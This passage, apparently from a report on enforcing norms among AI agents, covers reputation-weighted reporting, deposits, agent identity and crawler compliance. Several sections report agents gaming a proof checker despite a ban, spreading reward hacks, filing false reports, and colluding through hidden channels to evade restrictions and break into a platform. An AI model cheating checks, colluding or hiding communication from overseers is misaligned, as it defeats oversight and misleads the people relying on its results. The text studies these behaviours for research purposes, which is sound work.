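where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* is the number it has rejected. The constants work like a starting record of three reports, two of them accurate, so a new agent has a score of 2/3. Earlier reputation systems in this field helped agents choose partners, whereas this score determines how much weight the platform gives to an agent's accusations.

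Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the target. When the total reaches 2/3, the platform runs a check, updates the scores of all the agents that contributed, and resets the total. A single report from a new agent triggers a check, while an agent with a lower score needs support from others or has to report more than once. The platform never removes an agent for filing a false report.

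An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing accurate and false reports. Two accurate reports make up for each false one, so it can keep its starting score while a third of its accusations are false. EscRepVote, short for escalating RepVote, makes every further false report count for more:

ρ = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

If a new agent files a false report, its score falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + 3) = 1/3, so its next report adds only half of what a check requires. A second false report counts for 6, which lowers the score to 2/(3 + 9) = 1/6. The agent would then need 18 accurate reports to get back to 2/3.

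The table compares the two formulas with a version in which each false report counts for 3 but the penalty doesn't escalate. Ye and Steinhardt analysed that version mathematically.

| False reports | RepVote score | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote score | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 under each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
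| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4 / 12 / 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 6 / 18 / 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or higher can include up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed triple penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. This limit grows in proportion to the total number of reports under the first two formulas, but only with the square root of that total under EscRepVote.

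The same escalation eventually discredits honest agents that make occasional mistakes. If 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, its score is about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This matters little in a 15-round simulation, but on a permanent platform the busiest honest reporters could have the least influence. Such a platform would probably need old errors to fade, as with graduated sanctions.

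### How well the five mechanisms worked

The true-positive rate is the share of violators that a mechanism removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of compliant agents that it removes. Ye and Steinhardt plotted the first against the second over the rounds and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would produce. Random removal therefore scores 1, and a mechanism that steadily removes violators at three times the rate at which it removes compliant agents scores 3.

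The next table shows the scores for fine-tuned agents and for agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt, averaged over eight runs.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Marketing, prompted | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Chatbot, prompted | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, prompted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.10 | 2.18 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 5.07 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
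| Backfire | 1.95 | 1.73 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 3.26 | 1.41 | 3.35 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.39 | 3.93 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

The researchers tested 12 combinations of environment and non-compliant agent, including those with the two stronger prompts. Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 of them and tied in the other, so even a very small checker helped. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12. At an equal true-positive rate, the best mechanism had about half the false-positive rate of Naive.

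Backfire was much less consistent. It scored 6.83 when chatbot agents were explicitly told to abuse reports, because they filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. But with fine-tuned chatbot agents it scored 0.72, worse than random removal. In the marketing environment with the mildest prompt, Backfire and EscRepVote ended with about the same true-positive rate, but Backfire's false-positive rate was roughly twice as high. An operator that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

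Scoring reporters can also save computation, because the platform ignores some unreliable accusations without checking them. EscRepVote used less computation for checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, but up to 71% more in the other 4.

Small differences between scores mean little. For example, EscRepVote scored 2.76 with fine-tuned marketing agents over eight runs, but 3.40 in a separate test over four runs with the same settings. That test compared multipliers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for false reports. Ye and Steinhardt kept 3 because it scored highest in 6 of 9 combinations. A multiplier of 5 or 7 scored highest in the other three, which they attribute to chance variation between runs.

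### A judge, a ban and a fixed population

All these rates depend on which agents a language model, GPT-5 mini, judged to have broken a norm after each run. Any agent with at least one clear violation counted as a violator. A more thorough review with GPT-5.4 agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5 mini missed about a fifth to a quarter of the violators that GPT-5.4 identified, so some reports that the researchers counted as false may have been accurate. Both models came from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes. In a real dispute over an ambiguous norm, the parties might not accept either model's verdict.

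The platform could also remove any agent permanently, which a group can't do to a non-excludable party. For such a party, a confirmed report could lead to a restriction or a fine instead. Ye and Steinhardt suggest slowing agents down or suspending them temporarily, but they tested only removal. A low reliability score is also a weak threat to a non-signer, because it affects only the weight of the agent's accusations, which doesn't matter to an agent that never wanted to report anyone.

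The half-and-half split matters when an operator interprets the false-positive rate. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. Three-quarters of the removed agents are violators if half the population are, but only a quarter are if violators make up 10% of the population. The rates might improve with fewer dishonest reporters, but the experiments don't test this. The researchers also didn't model agents that adapt to their own scores, coordinate their reports or try to manipulate the checker.

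### The theorem provers that objected

Reports also need somebody to receive them, and Google DeepMind had nobody in place to do so in the experiment described in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026. Its researchers wanted to see how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on 71 mathematical problems. The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They could post on a public board, message one another and read a library to which the system added every accepted proof. In the prompt, the researchers required genuine proofs and warned the agents that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

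Clark (2026) recounts in *DeepMind's cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* that the group of agents had correctly solved 37 problems after 57 minutes. One agent then found a shortcut that made the automatic checker accept proofs that didn't prove the intended theorem. Others copied it from the library and shared it in messages. Within 27 minutes they had claimed the remaining 34 problems.

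Of the study's 100 agents, Clark reports that 9 used the shortcut despite the ban, 5 hesitated before joining them, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. So 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the shortcut opposed it. All 100 ran on the same model and had the same ban in their prompts, but each had its own mathematical persona, and those that noticed the shortcut came across it in different circumstances.

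Competition helps explain why some agents changed sides. The first accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so an honest agent's work could all be wasted if a fake, which took far less effort, was accepted first. Some agents had also seen fakes enter the library without consequences. One of them concluded that the warning in the prompt was "a bluff", according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026).

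The objectors acted on their own initiative. An agent named prover-beta lost a difficult problem, found the fake proofs in the library, warned three peers and stopped working until someone restored the contest's integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, posted a public warning and left. Others called for the organisers to withdraw the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed fixes, including a separate check that an agent had proved the theorem the organisers set.

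None of this stopped the cheating. Kumari (2026) notes in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the objectors couldn't withdraw a fake proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They sent formal complaints through a feedback channel, but the researchers didn't read them until after the run. There was therefore no chance of a penalty, however severe the warning in the prompt sounded. The boycott also left more problems for the cheats to claim.

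Anyone reading the complaints would have had to act quickly, because the agents were using the shortcut to claim one problem every 48 seconds on average. A ten-minute delay would have allowed about 13 more false solutions. An automatic pause on new submissions could have given the organisers time to investigate. But if a complaint can pause a contest or cancel a rival's proof, agents have a reason to file false complaints, as agents did in Ye and Steinhardt's markets. The DeepMind agents had no comparable incentive, because their complaints had no effect.

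### Whether open channels favour enforcement

Objectors discovered the shortcut and warned others through the same library and messages that had spread it. DeepMind's researchers conclude that developers shouldn't simply cut off communication. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes their argument that agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones. The researchers recommend structured channels that people can audit and monitor, along with graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to make.

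Agents have created such channels in practice. Clark describes a group of agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were meant to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to publish about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions.

In a larger case, around 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on cybersecurity tests and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case in August 2026. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports, and some sacrificed their own results to help the group.

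These cases are evidence that closing official channels doesn't reliably stop agents from communicating, but much weaker evidence that open channels lead to enforcement. DeepMind's channels were open, but nobody monitored them, and the cheats still took every remaining problem. The OpenAI agents also differed from DeepMind's in their models, tasks and incentives, so the secrecy of their board may not explain why they cooperated against the rules. The Next Web reports that the behaviour in DeepMind's study recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show what would have happened with other channels.

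*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses controlled experiments to help separate the effect of seeing a cheat from that of hearing a warning. Agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

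Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. The visible code may have shown them how to cheat, even though it was labeled as rejected. A monitored channel would therefore need to hide or quarantine a known cheat as well as mark it as rejected.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, particularly before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label a cheat as accepted or rejected, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. The DeepMind objectors faced the second situation, since the library contained only accepted proofs. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 12% were cheating after three rounds if honest agents posted warnings, compared with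 30% if they stayed silent.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results may not carry over to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and didn't test whether agents without an official channel would create a secret one. To test DeepMind's recommendation, researchers could give identical groups of agents the same flawed checker and vary only whether they can communicate openly, whether anyone reads their complaints, and whether that reader can suspend a submission.

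## Identity, deposits and control of access

Reports and penalties have little effect on an agent that can return under a new name. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a removed agent stayed out for the rest of the run. On an open network, the agent's owner could start a new copy with an empty record within seconds.

Suppose the five-agent project fines an agent 8 points for withholding and collects the fine in the next round. The agent can take its 16 points, abandon its name and never pay. If it starts again under a new name, it loses only the price of that name and the value of any reputation attached to the old one. If these total less than 6 points, the agent gains by withholding even when the others catch every breach.

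### Why free names are costly

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation a community loses when new names are free. In their model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. In every period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Anyone can look up a name's full history.

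With permanent names, the players can punish whoever broke the rule in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. If new names are free, a player can defect, collect 2 points and come back as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but in a large population somebody defects by mistake or out of malice in almost every period, so cooperation would soon end.

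A more robust solution is to impose dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with veterans even though the veterans often defect against them. Veterans then keep their names to avoid owing dues again. The average payoff per period is about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period, compared with 1 under permanent names. The community loses about 5% of the possible payoff if a tenth of the players leave each period, and 14% if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers owe dues too because nobody can tell them apart from returning defectors.

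Turnover among AI agents could be very high, since an owner can create an agent for a single task. Dues would then use up much of what the agents gain by cooperating, unless the record is attached to the owner instead of the agent.

### Tying an agent to a person or firm

A record can follow an owner without revealing who the owner is. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that certifies one pseudonym per person in each community. In their analogy for the cryptography, the applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one, although it might guess if the pseudonym appears right after the application.

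Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe similar systems for AI agents. They use "identity binding" to mean verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when somebody needs it, for example for legal action. A separate agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, so a website could block a misbehaving copy without blocking every customer of the same developer.

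An ID could also carry certificates about how the agent works, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its owner has given it. But a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Agents could also steal IDs, and an owner might pay other people to register on its behalf.

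*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering it in advance. The agent is given "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that its vendor can then search for. Simple canaries use particular words, while more robust ones depend on meaning, so they survive paraphrasing and an agent that filters them out does worse at its task. The method requires a vendor that keeps records and cooperates, so an owner can avoid being traced by running an open model on their own computers.

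### How large a deposit has to be

Even if the others know who owns an agent, they may struggle to collect a fine from an owner abroad or one without money. A deposit avoids this problem. The agent hands over a sum before it joins, forfeits it if somebody proves a breach, and otherwise gets it back when it leaves. If *B* is the deposit and *p* is the chance that a breach leads to forfeiture, the deposit deters an agent that would gain *G* from the breach when

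*pB* > *G*.

This is the earlier deterrence condition with a deposit in place of a fine. With a deposit, however, taking a new name doesn't help the agent, because it would have to leave the old deposit behind and post another.

The deposit must be larger when proof is slow. If an agent can withhold for ten rounds before anyone proves it, it gains 60 points, so the deposit has to exceed 60 even if proof is certain in the end. An honest owner that pays 1% interest per round to borrow this sum loses 0.6 points per round, which is little compared with the 10 points its agent earns when all five contribute. But an owner that can raise only 30 points can't join, even if its agent is honest.

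A uniform charge works even less well if participants differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick show this for nonrefundable entry fees. In their example, players stay for ten periods on average, so full cooperation is worth 10 points to each. A poor player values a unit of money at 1 point and a wealthy player at 0.01. A player gains 1 point by defecting once, so the fee for a new name has to exceed 100 units to deter the wealthy player, but the poor player would pay at most 10. A fee of 10 would let both in, and the wealthy player could keep defecting and buying new names.

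Deposits are easier on honest participants because they get the money back, but poor owners still have to raise it first. An operator could set deposits according to activity, so that an agent sending ten requests a day posts much less than one sending a million. The operator would then have to stop large owners from splitting their activity among many small agents, which again requires some check on identity.

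Deposits also require someone to judge whether an agent broke the norm. Friedman and Resnick consider this a disadvantage, since a simple entry fee needs no judge. The judge should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from finding agents guilty.

A deposit, like a contract penalty, deters agents from signing norms they don't intend to follow, but it doesn't deter them from refusing to sign. To affect an agent that refuses, the others need to control access to something it can't get without a deposit.

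### Points where an agent needs a service

Most agents depend on services that their providers can withhold. An agent may run on a hosting company's servers, call a model through a developer's interface and pay through a card network. Each provider could make access conditional on an ID, a deposit or acceptance of a norm, which is a form of issue linkage.

Chan and colleagues suggest that websites and other digital services set up agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from other traffic. A booking site could admit only agents with an ID to its channel, and let them make more requests there than through its ordinary pages. If a malicious instruction started to spread from agent to agent, the site could close the channel and keep serving people. The channel would be much less useful if most agents stayed on the ordinary pages. Agents are getting better at using these pages, so Chan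 and colleagues think efforts to promote channels may be time-sensitive.

Agents could also enforce such requirements themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* describes a system in which governments or other central bodies issue IDs and agents avoid dealing with any agent that lacks one.

Access points matter most where agents' dealings affect people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents by their permeability, meaning how easily they and the human economy affect each other. A sealed-off simulation with play money, for example, is impermeable. They also distinguish designed economies from those that emerge as people adopt agents. They expect a large, permeable economy to emerge by accident unless people change course.

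In a permeable economy, a failure among agents can harm people who never dealt with them. Tomašev and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. But they say a completely sealed economy would be useless, since an agent can't book its user a hotel room without dealing with the outside world. One compromise is a special currency for agents, with human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. An agent that broke the norm could then keep trading inside the agent economy but have trouble cashing out.

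No single actor can decide how open the economy is. If four of five marketplaces require a deposit, the fifth can attract the agents that don't want to post one. Each marketplace then has a reason to drop the requirement, although all might prefer that everyone kept it. Access control can thus become another social dilemma, among the marketplaces themselves. Having fewer marketplaces makes agreement easier but also gives them more power over everyone else.

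### How well crawlers obey robots.txt

Web crawlers are a good test of these ideas because any crawler can ignore robots.txt and still read an open page. In *Your site, your rules*, written for their employer Cloudflare, Lee and Becker say that for about 30 years websites let crawlers in because search engines sent visitors back. AI answers have weakened this exchange. *terms.txt* cites a Pew study of Google searches in March 2025 that found users clicked a traditional result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

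In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. They kept the site's usual file for two weeks as a baseline, then used three stricter versions for two weeks each. The first specified a 30-second wait between requests, the second allowed access to only one directory, and the third banned access to every page. The second and third versions exempted eight search-related crawlers.

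The table shows compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. For the delay, compliance is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two versions, it is the share of requests that were for pages the file allowed, including robots.txt itself.

| Crawler | Operator promises to comply | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
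| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| BrightEdge | Yes | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Average compliance across all crawlers was 0.62 for the delay, 0.31 for the single directory and 0.26 for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less often. But several crawlers had already been waiting 30 seconds under the baseline file, so part of the higher score for the delay comes from crawlers that didn't have to change their behavior. And 15 of the 47 crawlers in the full-ban test, including BrightEdge's, never requested robots.txt during it, so they may not have known about the ban. The results also come from a single site.

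A promise predicted conduct poorly for BrightEdge but well for ClaudeBot and GPTBot under the full ban. Operators can also withdraw a promise. ChatGPT-User fully obeyed the ban in early 2025, but OpenAI dropped its commitment for ChatGPT-User's fetches that December.

### Signed requests and paid access

A crawler usually identifies itself with a line of text that any other crawler can copy. Kim and colleagues found signs of such impersonation for 18 crawlers. Over 90% of the traffic under each crawler's name came from one network, and the rest came from others. Only 33 of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name looked suspicious, but the university had already filtered out many likely impostors.

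Cryptographic signatures make impersonation much harder. Under a protocol called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The crawler signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public one. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

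The protocol is not yet a standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a working-group draft published at the Internet Engineering Task Force on 1 September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, and advises websites to keep relying on older checks such as network addresses.

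A valid signature shows who sent a request but not whether the sender follows any norm. Cloudflare therefore stopped admitting verified crawlers by default, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026). Access now depends on what the crawler does and what the site's owner allows. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new domains is to block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, while still admitting search crawlers. A verified crawler that ignores a site's stated preferences may lose its verified status, whereas robots.txt never included a penalty for ignoring it.

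Website operators can also charge for access. Cloudflare opened a marketplace for paid crawling in 2025. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that the company announced wallets and optional identity for AI agents in August 2026, which extends paid access from crawlers to any automated visitor. An operator who has been paid has less need to know whether the visitor is trustworthy.

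Signatures and payments don't expose a crawler that poses as a person's browser, as xAI's fetcher did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Most human visitors don't sign their requests either, so a missing signature doesn't identify a crawler. The website can look for automated behaviour or set a test, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such tests don't reliably stop browsing agents. A disguised crawler will start to pay only if the price is lower than what its operator would spend on the disguise and expect to lose from being blocked.

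It is uncertain how much the law helps websites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues recount that in August 2026 a US appeals court vacated a retailer's preliminary injunction against a shopping agent. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent as automated.

### Privacy, gatekeepers and wrongly blocked agents

Websites could close the gap by requiring every visitor to prove their identity, but then people could no longer browse anonymously. Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of exposure can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Stolen records could also help attackers pick valuable targets. A pseudonym like Friedman and Resnick's would reduce these risks, and so would a credential that proves only that some real person is responsible.

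Websites may turn away an agent because it identifies itself honestly. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, who work for Evolutionairy AI, visited 555 merchants' websites with two automated visitors that identified themselves as automated. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. They made no comparable count with an ordinary browser, so the figure doesn't show how many of these sites a disguised agent could have read. Still, an owner whose honest agent can't open a travel site has an obvious reason to try disguising it.

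A site can also block an agent because of what others do. A signature usually identifies the service that runs an agent, and Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that websites see these services but not the users behind them. If one user abuses a site, the site may have to block everyone who uses the same service. IDs for individual copies of an agent would allow narrower blocks but would take away some of users' privacy.

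The companies that control access may favour themselves or their largest customers. Cloudflare verifies crawlers, sets default rules and runs a marketplace for access, and one of its employees is writing the signature protocol with a Google employee. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers also support another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents. Wide support makes a protocol more useful, but it also makes exclusion more damaging for an agent that fails the check.

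Large crawler operators also have power over websites. If a company uses the same crawler for search and AI training, a small website that blocks it may disappear from search results. Lee and Becker argue that this gives established search companies an unfair advantage and tempts newcomers to evade the rules. Cloudflare now applies a site's ban on training to these crawlers, including Googlebot. This gives Google a reason to separate search from training, but until it does, a website that enforces the ban risks losing visitors from search.

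## Whether non-signers may be bound by a norm they rejected

Deposits, restrictions and sanctions put the same pressure on an agent that wants a free ride as on one that thinks the norm is wrong. The two kinds of refusal look alike in the five-agent project because it offers only one way to cooperate. If a group could cooperate in several ways, an agent might reject one norm and willingly keep another. The signers would then have to consider whether they are justified in imposing their norm on that agent, as well as whether they are able to.

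### When agents want different norms

Suppose two companies' agents need a common format for exchanging data. Format B suits the first company better, and format S suits the second. If the agents choose different formats, neither gains anything. The table gives the first agent's points, then the second's.

| | Second agent uses B | Second agent uses S |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent uses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
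| First agent uses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two agents choosing a shared format face a bargaining problem, because the game has several efficient equilibria and the agents rank them differently. An outcome is efficient if no agent could do better without another doing worse. The problem isn't a social dilemma, since neither agent gains by departing from a format they both use.

Format B can be defended on the principle of producing the larger total, 5 points instead of 4, and format S on the principle of giving more to whichever agent gets less, 2 points instead of 1. The agents could also choose between the formats by tossing a coin that both can see, which would give them averages of 3 and 1.5 points. This maximises the product of their average payoffs, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed.

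Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs to show how agents with reasonable principles can fail to cooperate. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total payoff and the other trains its own to help whoever gets less, the agents choose different formats and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

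Some objections to a norm are just self-serving. Suppose one outcome gives two players 15 and 10 points, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second outcome gives the second player 1 more point and the first player 14 fewer. No impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would favour it. The free-rider in the five-agent project also has a weak case. Full cooperation has a larger total, a higher lowest payoff and a larger product of payoffs than the outcome in which the free-rider gets 16 points and the others get 6 each. An agent with a real objection would have to propose a different norm, such as smaller contributions from poorer owners.

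### Agents trained under different norms

Earlier research on learning agents mostly used games with one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues compared two such games with two bargaining problems. The first bargaining problem was the format game above, played repeatedly. In the second, a red and a blue agent collected coins on a grid. They could collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, which gave the largest total reward but favoured one of them. Only the agent of the same colour could collect a "disagreement coin". Under an egalitarian norm, the disadvantaged agent would be able to take some of these coins without retaliation.

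The researchers used two learning methods. In one, called LOLA, each agent takes into account how its partner learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. Each agent learns to cooperate in a way that maximises a chosen standard, such as the total payoff, and also learns how to punish. It switches to punishment when its partner seems to defect.

Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the games with one obvious solution. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse if they followed the same standard and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA had no explicit standard, but separate training runs of the format game settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from those runs failed to cooperate with each other. So two developers could create a disagreement without either choosing a norm.

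The tit-for-tat agents had no good response to partners that followed a different norm. In the format game, they didn't treat the mismatch as defection, but they couldn't change formats either. In the coin game, they sometimes mistook a partner's fairer norm for defection and punished it. Signers that fine every departure from their own norm could make the same mistake.

Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a set of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only if no such disagreement explains the partner's conduct. They use the term "norm-adaptive" for an agent that can follow several norms. Cooperation improved significantly even when only one of the two agents was norm-adaptive. In the format game, it failed only when the agents shared no acceptable standard.

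But an adaptive agent can be exploited. If it accepts both formats and its partner accepts only one, they will use the partner's. The next table shows the average payoffs if two flexible agents settle on each format half the time, leaving out the points they lose while searching for a match.

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on S |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
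| First agent insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. If the owners choose without knowing each other's choice, then in one equilibrium each makes its agent insist a third of the time. Both agents then insist in one case out of nine and get nothing. Flexibility therefore reduces the original disagreement but creates a new bargaining problem for the owners over how flexible to be.

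The experiments also made disagreement easier to recognise than it would be in practice. Every agent knew the other's payoffs, and the researchers supplied the list of standards. A real agent might not be able to tell whether its partner has a different idea of fairness or is only pretending to.

### Fairness in language-model bargaining

Language models show some fairness when they negotiate, but they may abandon it when their interests conflict sharply. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents behaved symmetrically when they valued the good almost equally, even though one could have gained by deviating. Once the gap in their valuations grew large enough, they abruptly became selfish. An agent that seems to accept an equal split may therefore reject it when the valuations are further apart.

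*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that updated their beliefs statistically. The programs bargained aggressively and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. The groups could still reach similar total gains, so similar totals aren't evidence that they followed the same norm. An agent that accepts most offers avoids deadlock, but a partner that insists on its own terms can exploit it, as in the table.

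*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi in which third-party enforcement partly reduced unfair bargaining by language models. The 2026 paper concludes that training alone can't reliably make agents follow a norm, and recommends building constraints into the system that runs them. Such a constraint could stop an agent from completely ignoring fairness. But its designers would still have to choose a standard of fairness, and the agents' owners might disagree about which one to use.

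### Permission to enforce and a duty to obey

If the parties can't agree on a norm, the signers may try to enforce theirs anyway. Vallentyne (2006), in *Robert Nozick, Anarchy, State and Utopia*, distinguishes a state's legitimacy from its authority. A state is legitimate if its use of force is usually morally permissible, and it has authority if people usually have some moral obligation to obey it. Signers might likewise be permitted to stop an agent from damaging a server even if the agent's owner has no duty to obey the rest of their norm.

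Many of the signers' options don't involve force. They can refuse to trade with a non-signer, or give it less of something they own. Even the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard defended the right to boycott. The harder cases are fines that take points an agent earned elsewhere, bans on what it does with its own resources, and cuts to its share of something the signers don't own.

### Nozick's independents

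Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate an area, but a few people, whom he calls independents, don't join. They judge for themselves whether the agency's clients have wronged them, and punish or take compensation from those they think have.

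Nozick first considers keeping independents off the clients' land. This fails if the independents can retaliate from outside or fly in by helicopter. In the terms used for AI agents, such independents are non-excludable.

The agency's clients also have reason to fear mistaken punishment. Nozick argues that anyone may resist a method of judging guilt that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be reliable. The agency may therefore stop independents from using such methods on its clients. It is not entitled to ban a method just because it is slightly less reliable than its own, or to interfere when independents settle disputes among themselves by methods they all accept.

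Nozick holds that power over people who haven't consented can be legitimate only if it enforces moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. On his view, a dominant protective agency gets no special rights from its size and has only the rights its clients transferred to it. An independent, someone who is not a client, has the same right to resist unreliable methods but usually lacks the strength to use it against the agency.

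### Paying people for what they may not do

The independents may never have punished an innocent person, and the ban leaves them unable to defend themselves. Nozick therefore adds a principle of compensation, under which people who ban an action that only might harm them must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

Nozick illustrates his principle of compensation with a driver who has epilepsy. The driver might never have an accident, but others may ban him from driving to make themselves safer, and they must then make up for the disadvantage. If he needs $6,000 a year for taxis and would have spent $4,000 on a car, they owe him $2,000. The principle covers people whom a ban leaves worse off than is normal in their society. The others owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer that loses only its most profitable process and has other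 ways to make a living.

Nozick argues that people may have a right to ban an action only if they compensate those the ban disadvantages. This is his reply to the objection that people with a right to ban the action owe no compensation, and people without that right shouldn't ban it at all. The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to protect them against the agency's own clients. The agency can charge for this protection, but not so much that the independent remains at a disadvantage.

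Suppose a non-signer responds to suspected cheating by flooding the suspected agent with requests. By Nozick's argument, the signers may ban this if the non-signer's way of detecting cheats is unreliable. They would also have to protect the non-signer from signers who cheat it, perhaps by letting it use their complaints process for a fee it can afford.

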